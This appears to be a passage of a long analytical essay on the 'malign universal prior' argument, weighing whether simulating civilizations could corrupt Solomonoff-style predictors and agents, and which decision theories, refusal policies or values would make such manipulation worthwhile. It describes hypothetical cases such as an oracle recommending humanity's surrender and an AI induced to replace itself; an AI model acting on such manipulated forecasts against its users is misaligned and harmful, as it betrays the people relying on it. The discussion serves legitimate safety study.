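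The inductor can be influenced without an unusual decision theory. On the first route, it only makes forecasts. For the second, a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that even a causal agent will do what the simulators want if it concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in their simulations and that they reward obedience. The commenter called this a form of acausal trade (a bargain between parties who can't communicate). Wyeth replied that merely believing you may be in a simulation isn't a trade, and that a causal agent will only "pay rent" to a universe it believes it is in. Whether or not this is a trade, the inductor acts on what it expects to happen to it. Only the civilization has to care about a connection that isn't physical.

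### How strong the connection has to be

Christiano asked Cohen whether the correlation between the civilization's act and the inductor's conclusion is good enough to give the civilization a reason to act. Link strength, written d, measures this correlation. It is 0 if the inductor's forecast doesn't follow the civilization's policy at all and 1 if the forecast follows it completely.

In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full with probability 99% if the agent takes one box and 1% if the agent takes both, so d, the difference between these probabilities, is 0.98. Taking one box gives up $1,000 but raises the expected contents of the opaque box by d times $1,000,000, so it is worthwhile whenever d is above 0.001. If the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time, d would be 0.002 and taking one box would still be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that errors in the predictor's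 model weaken the dependence without removing it. A weak link can therefore justify a project if the possible gain is large enough compared with the resources the project requires.

Now suppose an inductor estimates what fraction of civilizations with short programs would act. Suppose also that a tenth of them decide by reasoning that always reaches the same conclusion as this civilization's, and that another 2% would act whatever this one decides. An accurate inductor estimates 12% if this civilization acts and 2% if it doesn't, so d is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.1. If raising the estimate from 0 to 100% would be worth 1,000 units and the gain is proportional to the increase, acting is worth 100 units. That justifies a project that uses resources worth 50 units, but not one that uses 300 units' worth.

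Causal decision theory gives d = 0, because the act doesn't cause the estimate. Evidential and functional decision theory both give d = 0.1, because a tenth of the civilizations reason alike. Suppose instead that the same ten-point gap came from an inherited taste for grand projects, which makes some civilizations act, and that the inductor knows how common the taste is. This resembles the smoking lesion problem, so functional decision theory would give d = 0. Evidential decision theory might still give 0.1, unless the civilization already knows whether it has the taste, in which case it learns nothing new from acting.

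The gain isn't exactly proportional to the estimate either. If manipulators would outweigh the intended model by 1,024 to 1 when certain to act, an estimate of 12% gives them odds of about 123 to 1, or 99.2% of the combined weight. An estimate of 2% still gives them about 95.3%. The civilization's decision therefore moves the forecast by less than four percentage points, because the other manipulators already hold most of the weight at 2%. If the full odds were only 10 to 1, the two estimates would give manipulators about 55% and 17%, and the decision would matter far more. A civilization with a large lead can therefore leave the work to others who want the same thing, if there are any.

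The more serious objection is that a realistic inductor's estimate may hardly depend on any civilization's decision. The inductor may base the estimate on the civilization's physics, its size and the sort of values that evolution tends to produce, all of which would be the same whether or not the civilization acted. The civilization would then get whatever influence the estimate gave it even if it did nothing, so any resources it put into the project would be wasted. An inductor can also deliberately lower d by adopting a policy of ignoring manipulators.

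In nostalgebraist's version of this objection, beings in computable universes can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to use that influence. They can reason about something like the speed prior, but they can't influence it, because it gives less weight to slower programs and very little to programs as slow as theirs. A commenter replied that the inductor can take slow programs into account without running them, by using quick reasoning to work out what they would print, and that the civilization can simulate that reasoning. On this view, the better the inductor reasons about the prior, the more control the civilization has.

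The commenter's reply explains how d could be above zero, but it doesn't show that quick reasoning would track the civilization's actual decision. Nate Soares gives a reason to think it might in *Notes on can you control the past*, where he describes Omicron, a predictor too weak to foresee what someone will draw but perfectly able to foresee whether they will take one box. Somebody who reduces the problem to a simple, abstract choice is easy to predict, even if the rest of their mind isn't. Wei Dai also allows for partial connections, since his example of a logical consequence includes a program that reproduces only the first bit of another program's output. An inductor that can work out only whether the civilization would act at all could still depend on the civilization's decision.

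To move a forecast in a chosen direction, however, a manipulator needs the inductor to work out which way it would push, as well as whether it would push at all. Suppose the inductor in the example guesses the direction correctly only 60% of the time. Of the ten percentage points that the civilization's decision adds to the estimate, on average six push the forecast the right way and four push it the wrong way, so the useful part of d falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

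One commenter under Wyeth's post thinks that the inductor couldn't work out the direction of the influence, because the hypothesis that somebody is simulating us is compatible with any values the simulators might have. Wyeth replies that if there were only one Adversaria, Solomonoff induction would predict its values, though this might be difficult in practice. If there were several, their values might still have enough in common for them to push the same way. That is plausible for very general aims, such as gaining control over resources, but much less so for an exact sequence of bits, such as the text of a program that a civilization wants somebody to run.

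The civilization must also estimate d, and nobody has a reliable method for this. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback is that it lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason from logically impossible assumptions. If the civilization's procedure in fact outputs "act", then asking what the inductor would conclude if it output "don't act" is like asking what would follow if 6,288 plus 1,048 didn't equal 7,336. They consider the problem technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them. But people learn to notice this by dealing with each other and finding out when they were wrong, which the civilization can't do with inductors.

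### How many civilizations would reason this way

Christiano accepted that the argument depends on this. He wrote to Cohen that if only a small fraction of agents consider such a connection a reason to act, the manipulators' probability is lower, and if none do, the whole argument fails. He expected this to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect some agents to follow functional decision theory. People who live among good predictors do better if they keep promises after the reason for making them has passed, as in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A civilization whose members can read each other's intentions or inspect each other's source code might therefore come to favour the theory. But the advantage comes from neighbours who can reward or punish them, so it gives no support to projects whose only beneficiaries are in other universes.

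*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that an acausal theory can be the best one by its own standard without helping its followers acquire more resources, so selection won't necessarily favour them. A long-lived civilization might still adopt such a theory on reflection, as some human philosophers have, but nobody knows how common that would be. In the same exchange with Cohen, Christiano said his main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to influence an inductor at all. He thought the answer might depend on the kind of inductor and how much time it has to reason.

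## Whether refusing to be influenced removes the motive

Even a civilization that accepts acausal reasoning will leave inductors alone if none of them would respond. People who know Christiano's argument can avoid the universal prior, or consult it and decline to do what a manipulator wants. If all inductors did one or the other, and civilizations could predict this, no civilization would have a reason to write on an output channel.

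### If everyone distrusts the prior

In an addendum to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu treats human reasoning as evidence of how civilizations in other universes reason. If people decide that the prior is too dangerous to base decisions on, those civilizations may well decide the same. In that case, no decision anywhere would depend on the prior, so a civilization would gain nothing by using resources to influence it.

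This argument works without an unusual decision theory. Avoiding a tool that strangers may have rigged is ordinary caution, and even a civilization that follows causal decision theory has no reason to rig a tool if it predicts that potential users have also noticed the danger and won't use it.

In the discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist reaches a similar conclusion from the manipulators' side. If everyone lives inside some program and is trying to work out which one, then manipulators and their victims are the same sort of being. A civilization that writes false bits spends resources making reality a place where beings like itself can't trust their forecasts. All of them would be better off if none did it, and those who reason alike can notice this and stop. On this view they could keep using the prior, because choosing to manipulate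 others amounts to choosing that others will manipulate you. The other commenter in the exchange expected instead that everybody would know the prior could be tampered with, so nobody would rely on it and nobody would bother to tamper with it.

A single exception does more harm if everyone else trusts the prior than if everyone else abstains from using it. Suppose a civilization gains 1 unit from honest use of the prior and loses 100 if it is manipulated. If everyone trusts the prior and nobody tampers with it, each is 1 unit better off than if all had abstained. But one civilization that reasons differently could then exploit all the others, whereas it would have no victims if they had abstained. Abstaining is better once the chance of such an exception is above about 1%. Nostalgebraist gives a reason to worry less about exceptions. An inductor that only estimates how civilizations behave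 in general doesn't examine any particular one, so it wouldn't detect the exception. An inductor that actually runs the programs lacks this protection, because it would read whatever the exception wrote.

### Civilizations that use the prior too soon

Xu concedes that the symmetry fails if some universes don't realize the prior is dangerous or can't coordinate to avoid it. This could happen in a civilization with enormous computing power, where it may be feasible to start making decisions with a close approximation as soon as someone discovers the prior. On Earth, 52 years passed between Solomonoff's publication and Christiano's warning, and the delay did no harm because nobody had a computer that could approximate the prior closely. A civilization with a big enough computer might have spent those years acting on the prior's forecasts.

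The commenter who argued with nostalgebraist thinks there may also be whole worlds of powerful but naive agents, because the process that produced them never taught them good decision theory. The commenter thinks many humans would be easy victims too if they came to believe that simulators would punish them for disobeying. But manipulators would bother only with someone who can affect a great deal, is smart enough to think of the simulators and isn't smart enough to ignore blackmail. Few people are likely to meet all three conditions for long, since anyone clever enough to think of the simulators may soon think of ignoring them. Xu's example is worrying because the agent in it has power before it does this thinking.

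### Choosing the machine unpredictably

People who still want to use the prior could make their version of it hard to guess. A manipulator looks for inductors whose universal machine suits its own universe, and it may be able to predict which ones these are. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that the laws of a universe make some kinds of computation easy, and that its inhabitants will tend to build a machine that looks simple to them.

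Xu suggests choosing the machine using very precise historical data, such as the last digits of a century of temperature readings. A civilization would have to simulate that century in full detail to learn which machine the inductor used, and this could take more computation than the decision is worth.

Xu estimates that a manipulator gains 30 to 40 bits by choosing its targets, and that 20 to 30 of those bits come from picking out universes with a suitable machine. An unpredictable choice removes those bits and leaves the roughly 10 that come from concentrating on important decisions. Xu hopes that no civilization would then care about the decision.

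The proposal rests on two assumptions, and Xu doubts both. One is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. The other is that civilizations can't coordinate. Any machine selected using the data will favour some civilization, but if the civilizations have all agreed to push for the same compromise, it doesn't matter to them which one it favours.

Manipulators might also try to guess the machine instead of simulating the history. A reader of Matolcsi's post on simulated oracles proposed basing decisions on which side of one's face a falling leaf hits, so that simulators would have to model the whole Earth's weather. Matolcsi replied that they could replace the weather with a random number generator and lose nothing. This works when the simulators only want to see typical decisions. It works badly against Xu's proposal, because a manipulator guessing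 among a million machines is right one time in a million, and so loses the same 20 bits.

The defence also suits forecasters better than agents. For Solomonoff induction, changing the machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. Nobody knows of a similar guarantee for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses the prior to choose its actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes unlucky or adversarial machines that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Anyone picking an agent's machine at random would therefore need to pick from machines they had already checked, and a short list would make the choice easier for a manipulator to guess.

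### Refusal as a policy

An agent can also consult the prior but refuse to do what a manipulator wants, as some people refuse to give in to threats. If a threat costs $10 to make and a target who gives in hands over $1,000, the threat is worth making when the chance of success is above 1%. If the target is certain to refuse, the person making the threat loses $10.

Refusing is harder once the threat has arrived. If the punishment would leave the target 5,000 units worse off, giving in looks better at that moment, and a civilization that can predict this again has a motive to make the threat. The target therefore has to choose its policy in advance and judge that policy partly by which threats it attracts. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this policy selection and consider it a promising direction for decision theory.

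One commenter under nostalgebraist's post thinks that the inductor's ability to refuse defeats the whole argument. Manipulators can't communicate, so they could only coordinate by reasoning about each other's reasoning. The inductor can reason in the same way, so it knows their plan and refuses to change its behaviour. The manipulators can predict this, so they never try. But this assumes that the inductor can choose how to respond. A device that computes Solomonoff's formula only adds up weights, regardless of who wrote the bits, so it can't refuse anything. Its users can, but only if they notice the manipulation.

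Refusing protects an agent if the civilization can predict what that particular agent will do, but makes no difference if the civilization knows only how such agents usually behave. In the example above, threatening every target would remain worthwhile as long as more than one in 100 gave in, so the civilization would also threaten those who refused.

There are reasons to expect refusal to be common. A commenter under Matolcsi's post argues that agents who take such threats seriously don't last, because anyone could ruin them by repeatedly promising infinite rewards outside the simulation in return for five dollars. People don't hand over the five dollars in real life. The commenter also thinks that imaginary simulators have no leverage, since they are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. Matolcsi disagrees because, whatever simulators want, they would all like their target to hand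 power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then provides it. An agent can therefore give in to them without knowing who they are, so ignorance of their aims doesn't protect it.

### Whether an agent can refuse its own beliefs

Two commenters under Wyeth's post argued about whether a decision theory can provide this protection. One suspected that the whole problem comes from combining Solomonoff induction with a bad decision theory, such as causal or evidential decision theory. In this commenter's view, a better agent would refuse to do what the simulators want, because they only simulate agents that would give in.

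The other commenter asked where such an agent gets its picture of the situation. Every decision theory needs beliefs about what each action leads to, and those beliefs come from the prior, which the manipulators have influenced. To the agent, the manipulators' hypotheses don't look malign. "They're just beliefs about the way the world is," the commenter wrote. The agent can't disregard its beliefs because it suspects they were manipulated, since that suspicion would also be a belief that comes from the prior.

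The first commenter then tried to formalize the idea. Let A be the agent and M a civilization with different goals in a much simpler world. M is malign towards A if A's observations make it more probable that M is simulating A than that the real world is producing those observations. M will run the simulation only if it expects to influence A. If A takes no account of the simulation in its reasoning, M expects no influence and doesn't run it, so the probability that A is inside it is zero. The second commenter couldn't see what "taking no account" would mean for an agent that has to trust its own world model, and the two never settled this.

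A's refusal to be influenced doesn't change the length of the program that computes M's universe, and the first commenter's idea doesn't require it to. If M leaves its channel alone, the program that reads the channel prints something unrelated to A's observations and drops out of the sum. A probability of zero is still too strong, because M might misjudge A or simulate it for some other reason.

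The second commenter's objection is hard to answer when the world model is a black box. The commenter explains that the agent isn't told about simulators, and its model just starts predicting terrible results for most available actions. If the model predicts disaster when the agent crosses a bridge, the bridge may be broken, or a manipulator may want the agent to stay on this side. An agent that ignored predicted disasters would defeat the manipulator, but it would die the first time a bridge really was broken.

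To refuse only the manipulator, the agent has to examine the hypothesis and see that it includes the disaster because somebody wants to influence the agent. One commenter under nostalgebraist's post says victims differ from everyone else in not doing this. They work out which universe they are probably in and act on the answer without examining what that universe contains. Refusal can therefore protect an agent that reasons explicitly about who might be simulating it, as the Holy One does in Kosoy's story, but it does much less for an agent that receives only the forecasts.

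### Agents that weigh consequences

In the comments under Xu's post, Christiano suggested that anyone who hopes to rule out manipulators has to start from decisions instead of forecasts. Kosoy asked whether he meant decision theories that block acausal bargaining, since the attack resembles a bargain between the AI and the attacker. She gave an example of such bargaining in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. One agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to growing bananas, while another likes bananas but lives in a universe better suited to growing apples. If each can work out that the other exists and how it reasons, each can grow the other's fruit, and both gain as long as they care about fruit in a universe they will never see. A decision theory that rejected all such bargains might also stop the manipulators, but agents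 following it would lose the benefits of trades like this one.

Christiano instead had in mind an agent that values certain things wherever they occur and uses Solomonoff induction only to find out how its decisions are connected with them. Kosoy asked him to imagine that the AI had real evidence of being in a simulation, such as a physical constant whose exact value could be explained only by what simulators like to simulate. Christiano answered that an agent that judges policies by their consequences would still be fine, because manipulators may dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating what it considers morally valuable.

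For example, suppose an agent has one real copy and 1,000 simulated ones that it can't tell apart. All of them will make the same choice. The right choice is worth 1,000,000 units in the real world, and the simulators punish it by taking 1 unit from each simulated copy. The agent is about 99.9% sure that it will be punished for the right choice, but that choice still gains 999,000 units in total.

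Matolcsi tells a story about an oracle that doesn't weigh anything in this way. Humanity is in a dispute with its alien neighbours and asks the oracle how likely its president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it surrenders. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if humanity surrenders, so it recommends surrender. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability when people cared about the stakes, which are far higher in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute.

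Simulators could still try to persuade an agent that weighs stakes by offering it more. In the example with 1,000 copies, they would have to give each copy more than 1,000 units, for a total above the 1,000,000 units that the right choice is worth. Matolcsi regards such an offer as a fair deal and would want to accept good ones. A civilization might therefore still have a motive to approach the agent, but it would have to offer enough in return.

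How much the agent demands in return for doing what the manipulator wants depends on how it weights different universes. Another commenter under Wyeth's post worries that a mistaken prior would lead it to accept far too little. If the prior gives the manipulator's universe 1,024 times the weight of the agent's own, a reward of 1,000 units there counts as 1,024,000, and the agent will give up 1,000,000 units at home to get it. Wyeth expects experience to correct the mistake, at least for a causal agent, because it will notice when promised rewards don't arrive. The commenter answers that the agent may already have done something irreversible. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the simulators predict wonders if the AI replaces itself with a different AI and horrors if it doesn't. If the AI complies, it no longer exists by the time the wonders fail to appear.

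Christiano's protection also fails if the agent has to learn what is valuable from its own observations. For example, if an AI uses Solomonoff induction to work out what a human wants, a manipulator can corrupt the answer, and the AI will carefully weigh the consequences of its actions by the wrong values. The same danger arises in Xu's example of a utility function constructed with the prior.

Kosoy proposes a design called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, and the agent then looks for places in it where its own source code is running. The intended model no longer needs a complicated rule for locating the sensor, so manipulators lose an advantage that Kosoy thinks could be as large as 100 bits. She doesn't claim that this eliminates the manipulators' hypotheses, and Christiano doubted that it would solve the problem.

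The inductors that remain vulnerable are mostly forecasting devices whose users trust them, agents that still have to learn their values, and civilizations that acquired vast computing power before they understood the danger. A commenter under Matolcsi's post suggests protecting the devices by designing them with the sole goal of giving accurate answers to their makers in the base universe, but doesn't explain how to specify which universe that is.

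If 99 out of 100 equally important inductors refuse to be influenced, a civilization can gain at most what the remaining one is worth, which may not justify the resources the project requires. But in Christiano's scheme, the civilization divides its weight among the inductors it hopes to influence. If it excludes the 99 that refuse, the remaining one gets 100 times as much weight, a gain of about 6.6 bits. If the project is still worthwhile, that inductor is in more danger than if none had refused.

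## Which values would make the influence worth buying

A civilization that could influence an inductor has reason to do so only if it wants something in the inductor's universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano describing a search that covers only "the universes we care about". A civilization that cares only about its own universe would have no others to search.

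An exchange rate makes different values comparable. It measures how much a civilization values controlling a unit of resources, such as a star, in the inductor's universe compared with one at home. At a rate of 1, the civilization would give up a star at home for a star there. At a rate of 0.001, it would want 1,000 stars in return, and at 0 no number would be enough. These trades assume the civilization is certain to get the stars. If the project raises its chance of getting them by only ten percentage points, it should give up at most a tenth as much.

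### Caring only about home

A civilization whose values concern only its own universe has a rate of 0. Even if it is generous to every creature it could ever meet, it has no reason to influence an inductor for the inductor's sake. It might still act for an indirect reason, for example if somebody elsewhere would do something for it in return, or if it thought its own world was running on the inductor's computer.

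Members of a civilization may also disagree. Cohen considered a case where one person in 1,000 cares about the world's contribution to the universal prior. He doubted that the other 999 would let these people do as they liked, because he thought a world's output probably depends on the most complex features of its society, which everyone else cares about too. If Christiano is right that a few sites that use few resources would be enough, the minority could run the project with their own resources and wouldn't need much permission. In that case, a civilization that decides everything by majority vote would do nothing, while one that lets members spend their own shares might put a thousandth of its resources into the project.

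A single agent that gives 1% of its concern to other universes differs from a population in which 1% of members care only about them. If everything the agent values grows in proportion to resources, it should use each star's resources wherever they do the most good, which will often be in its own universe. Cohen objected to the idea that such an agent would have a 1% chance of acting as though it valued only other universes, and called this replacing judgement with tea leaves.

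### Wanting more of something anywhere

Some values don't depend on place. Christiano told Cohen that he imagined civilizations that care about something like human flourishing and see a way to get more of it in a universe where someone thinks about the prior. If such a civilization counts flourishing equally wherever it occurs, its exchange rate is about 1. The same is true of a civilization that wants less of something, such as pain, wherever it occurs. A commenter under nostalgebraist's post pointed out that some minds might not want worlds like ours to exist, and they would also have a reason to influence what happens here.

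Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, are the clearest human example. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai starts from the well-being that would be lost if our universe's resources went unused. He had suggested earlier that this amount seems small next to what some other universes could hold. A total utilitarian should therefore have been willing to trade influence here for influence in much richer universes, and might reasonably act as though they had. Wei Dai concedes that a total utilitarian may reject this reasoning, but thinks they could still look for much larger sources of value beyond our universe. The extra value would come from the far greater number of stars there, since a total utilitarian values each star no more than one here.

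One reader replied that bigger universes don't matter in proportion to their size. Given two equally simple universes of sizes 10²⁰ and 10³⁰, this reader might care twice as much about the larger one, but more likely 1.000001 times as much or exactly the same. If the reader cares equally about the two universes, a star in the larger one matters a ten-billionth as much as a star in the smaller one. A manipulator with these values would still have a motive, because it might gain control of a whole universe. If the inductor's users are choosing a utility function for their entire future, that future would matter to the manipulator about as much as everything in its own universe.

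A civilization may be unsure which of these views is right. Suppose it gives 90% probability to the view that the larger universe matters ten billion times as much as the smaller one, and 10% to the view that they matter equally. If it uses the smaller universe as its unit of value, the larger one is worth about nine billion on average. If it uses the larger universe as the unit, the smaller one is worth about a tenth on average, so the larger one matters only about ten times as much. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. The reader thought that anyone with 10% probability on equality shouldn't end up with a ratio as high as 100, which fits the second calculation. There is no generally accepted way to choose the unit, and here the choice changes the answer by a factor of nearly a billion.

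### When more at home hardly helps

A civilization with diminishing returns gets less from each additional star. Once everyone at home has a long and happy life, another star there may add very little, while the first star in a universe that contains nothing the civilization values could add a great deal.

This depends on what has diminishing returns. If the civilization wants a certain total amount of flourishing across all universes, then having plenty at home also makes flourishing elsewhere less valuable, and the exchange rate stays at 1 or below. The rate rises above 1 only if the civilization counts each universe separately, for example because it wants every universe to contain at least one good society. A civilization that wants variety would be similar, as long as the other universe allowed something it couldn't build at home.

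### Weighting universes by simplicity

There may be infinitely many universes, and a civilization with finite total concern can't care equally about all of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the argument in a discussion of the universal prior. At most 1,000 programs can each have a thousandth or more of the total probability, or the sum would exceed 1. So however someone assigns the probabilities, nearly all programs must get very little, including all those beyond some length. The same arithmetic applies to concern. But Carlsmith notes that the weights could rise for an enormous number of programs before falling, so the argument doesn't show that the simplest universe must count most.

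In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai lists several things the weights might mean. They might measure how real each world is, in which case a civilization can be mistaken about them. But Wei Dai finds it arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others, and an agent that hasn't observed anything yet has no information about which ones are. Alternatively, every possible world might be real, and the weights might measure how much the agent cares about each. Two civilizations could then use different weights without either making a factual error. *Probabilities are not the right concept* similarly argues that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world.

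Carlsmith is sceptical of weighting people by how simple they are to describe, and gives an example where the results look bad. God creates a million identical people, all called Joe, in numbered rooms. Suppose that each extra binary digit in a room's number divides its occupant's weight by three. Room 1 needs one digit and room 100 needs seven, so Joe 1 counts 729 times as much as Joe 100. Carlsmith imagines apologizing to Joe 100 for giving Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. The Joes are equally real and suffer equally, so he compares this weighting to a prejudice about hair colour. A civilization that agreed with him might still need to give distant universes less weight, but it would want a better reason than the length of their descriptions.

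Weighting universes by simplicity also tends to weaken the motive for manipulation. A manipulator has influence because its program is short, which may be partly because its universe has simpler laws than the inductor's. If the inductor's universe takes 30 more bits to describe, and the civilization measures simplicity as the inductor does, then a star there is worth about a billionth of a star at home. The civilization would have almost no reason to use its large advantage over the intended model. If that advantage instead comes entirely from the bits needed to locate the sensor, the two universes may be equally simple, in which case the civilization wouldn't discount the inductor's universe at all.

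### Three exchange rates compared

Suppose a civilization has a million stars at home, and the project would raise its chance of controlling a million stars in the inductor's universe by ten percentage points. The inductor's universe takes 10 more bits to describe than its own. The civilization in the last row values each universe by the logarithm of one plus the number of stars it controls there, so each doubling of a large number of stars adds about the same value.

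| Values | Worth of the first star elsewhere, in stars at home | Most it would pay for the project, in stars |
|---|---:|---:|
| More anywhere, all universes equal | 1 | 100,000 |
| More anywhere, weighted by simplicity | about 0.001 | about 98 |
| Diminishing returns in each universe, weighted by simplicity | about 677 | about 1,350 |

The civilization with diminishing returns values the first star elsewhere most, because its millionth star at home adds so little. But the million stars it might win also have diminishing returns, so it would give up far less for the whole project than the civilization that values all stars equally. Even 98 stars could support a lot of work. But if the difference in simplicity were 30 bits instead of 10, neither of the last two civilizations would give up even a hundredth of a star.

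### The motive in Christiano's story

Christiano later wrote a story to make his argument more vivid, though he called it unrealistic. It is told from inside a civilization that has spread through its universe and studied fundamental physics for a very long time. The civilization discovers that its entire physics fits in a Turing machine with 22 states, an extremely small program. It has also simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations and knows that perhaps one in a million develops Turing machines or something equivalent as its model of computation.

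The inhabitants see Turing machines as a by-product of how computer science happens to develop in some societies, not as beautiful or fundamental, so it is odd that their own physics is so simple in those terms. One explanation is that they exist mainly in the reasoning of someone who defined a universal prior using Turing machines. Suppose they had given this idea one chance in 10,000, and finding such simple physics is 1,000 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. They should now give it about 9%. Christiano says the clue isn't decisive, because some other simple structure could produce the same physics.

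The inhabitants still care a great deal about their own world, but they think the person reasoning about the prior may live in a more meaningful or important universe than theirs. They had already discussed this possibility and would have cared about it anyway, though the discovery makes it much more prominent. They decide to devote a tiny fraction of their resources to what Christiano calls a breakout, and begin a very long programme of research and construction.

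Because the inhabitants are indifferent to Turing machines, they can both have influence and want to use it. Their universe is simple by the inductor's measure, which gives them influence, but it need not be simple by their own. If the inductor's universe is 5 bits simpler than theirs by their own measure, a star there is worth 32 stars at home to them. A civilization that measured simplicity with Turing machines would have the same influence but would consider its own universe more important.

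The story therefore works only if the two measures differ in a particular direction. That seems possible, since people on Earth also disagree about which mathematical structures are natural. But the inhabitants also have to think that simplicity, or something close to it, makes a universe more important. If they only wanted as much flourishing as possible and counted it equally everywhere, they would learn something about their situation from the discovery about physics, but they would have no reason to value the inductor's universe more.

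### Whether other universes are worth caring about

Wyeth thinks that manipulators would have to care about the whole mathematical multiverse, and suspects that caring about it is a mistake. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* doesn't argue for that suspicion, but there are at least two reasons somebody might share it.

One is that the other universes may not exist. Some enthusiasts for the universal prior also accept the view, associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, that all mathematical structures are equally real. Carlsmith quotes an early post in which Christiano suspected that "the mathematical possibility of my thoughts implies conscious experience". Carlsmith replies that this is a large claim about reality, that such posts give almost no argument for it, and that nobody needs it to use the prior for prediction. A civilization could therefore understand Solomonoff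 induction perfectly and still think there is only one universe. If it thinks the inductor's universe has a 1% chance of existing, and cares only about what exists, its exchange rate falls by a factor of 100.

The other reason is that a multiverse containing every possible computation seems to leave nothing to change, since it already includes a world in which the inductor's users build what the civilization wants and a world in which they don't. But the computation in which the inductor reasons about this civilization has only one outcome, which may depend on what the civilization decides. The civilization can care about that outcome even if other computations turn out differently, just as a parent can care about one child's illness when some other children are sick and others are well.

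Wyeth's requirement may also be stronger than necessary. A civilization only needs to care about a universe where someone uses the prior, not every mathematical universe. It might care only about universes with creatures like its own members, or only about the one in which it thinks somebody is reasoning about it. Narrower concern leaves it fewer targets but avoids most of the philosophical commitments that Wyeth doubts.

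### Liking accurate predictions

Some civilizations in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* want to predict well for its own sake, perhaps because they enjoy it as people enjoy puzzles. Such a civilization doesn't need to work out what stars in another universe are worth to it, because it isn't trying to gain any. It would spend up to as many resources on a correct prediction as it thinks the prediction is worth, and could concentrate on inductors whose version of the prior favours its universe.

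Xu claims that the programs that do best at any prediction task are disproportionately likely to contain agents who want to do well at it. Many agents would want to do well when important decisions are at stake, as a means to other goals, but only those who value doing well for its own sake would bother with unimportant decisions. Xu is fairly confident that agents with many different goals will want resources, but warns that guesses about the specific values of simulated civilizations are likely to be wrong.

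Civilizations that value accurate prediction might protect an inductor, because they would keep forecasting honestly when manipulators started to lie. If they have three times the manipulators' weight, the false forecast gets only 25% of the two groups' combined weight. This protection may fail if the honest civilizations also try to make the inductor's world easier to predict, since they would then have a reason to influence its decisions.

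### Wanting one's own world to continue

Cohen argued that a false forecast would be suicide. People who believed that someone was running their world couldn't see its output, so their main clue about it would be that they still existed. If they believed they existed because the output was useful to somebody, they should infer that it had matched some stream of data so far. The safest policy would then be to carry on as before, and Cohen expected that almost everyone could be persuaded to support this.

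This motive can easily outweigh a gain elsewhere. Suppose the inhabitants think there is a 10% chance that somebody is running their world and would stop after a false output. If the rest of their future is worth a million stars, a false forecast carries an expected loss of 100,000 stars, which is the most that even the civilization in the table's first row would give up. Near the end of its history, when only a thousandth of that future remains, the same risk would mean an expected loss of only 100 stars. A civilization that could choose a late output channel might therefore wait until it had little left to lose, if it still had enough resources to do the work.

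Christiano replied that nobody is running the civilization. He also said that he had in mind output channels that haven't started yet, just as the intended model prints nothing from a camera until somebody builds the camera. A world whose output had matched an inductor's data for its whole history would be far less likely. There would therefore be no existing match to preserve by carrying on as before. Christiano added that the inhabitants live in infinitely many Turing machines, which produce output in different ways, so they wouldn't care about one of them as "their" machine. If so, stopping one would leave the others.

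These replies work well against a civilization that agrees with Christiano about its situation, but the motive depends on what the inhabitants believe. Some might think they are more likely to be in a running simulation than in somebody's abstract reasoning, and be too cautious to risk manipulating the output. Cohen guessed that 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to influence their world's output would be trying to survive. If all of them copied the inductor's data equally well, and those trying to survive stayed honest when the important decision came, a manipulator's false forecast would get only about 3% of their combined weight.

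Cohen also described a much gentler way to influence whoever might be watching. If he had to devote his life to controlling the prior, he would try to make his world develop as he wanted people to think worlds develop, for example by showing that virtue is rewarded. He thought this was very unlikely to work. A commenter under nostalgebraist's post likewise thought a civilization might make its moral standards very clear in case someone sympathetic simulated it. This would be worthwhile even if the civilization got very little in return, because one that already wants to live by those standards gives up almost nothing.

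### What evolution and reflection would favour

Natural selection happens inside a universe. A group that spends part of its wealth on influencing inductors has less left for descendants, defence and expansion at home, and nothing it achieves elsewhere helps it survive. Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post made a related point about the civilizations that want to write themselves into our world, arguing that nobody can evolve a desire to come into existence.

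Evolution can still produce values that apply beyond the situations in which they evolved. Human sympathy probably developed among people who lived together, yet some people now give money to strangers on other continents. But such concern weakens with distance. A commenter under Xu's post argued that people learn to associate goodness with particular things they have experienced, such as a relative in front of them, and much less with abstractions many steps removed. An evolved civilization may therefore agree that other universes matter and still do very little about them.

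Christiano's argument assumes civilizations that come to control much of their universe, and those that succeed may be the ones whose members keep wanting more resources than they can use. While there is unclaimed space at home, such a civilization gains more by expanding into it than by influencing an inductor. Once it has filled its universe, other universes may be the only place left to grow. But its members might want only resources they can reach, in which case they would fight over what they already have.

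Reflection might lead someone to care about other universes. Someone who decides that a person's location makes no moral difference may find it hard to explain why a person's universe should. Wei Dai's reasoning about astronomical waste has this form. But others reflect carefully and conclude that value has an upper limit, or that only the actual world matters. In his reply to Wyeth arguing for the power of simulations, Wei Dai explicitly assumes that civilizations at our stage are fairly likely to develop the technology to run such simulations and to want to use it in this way. Human disagreement gives this assumption only modest support.

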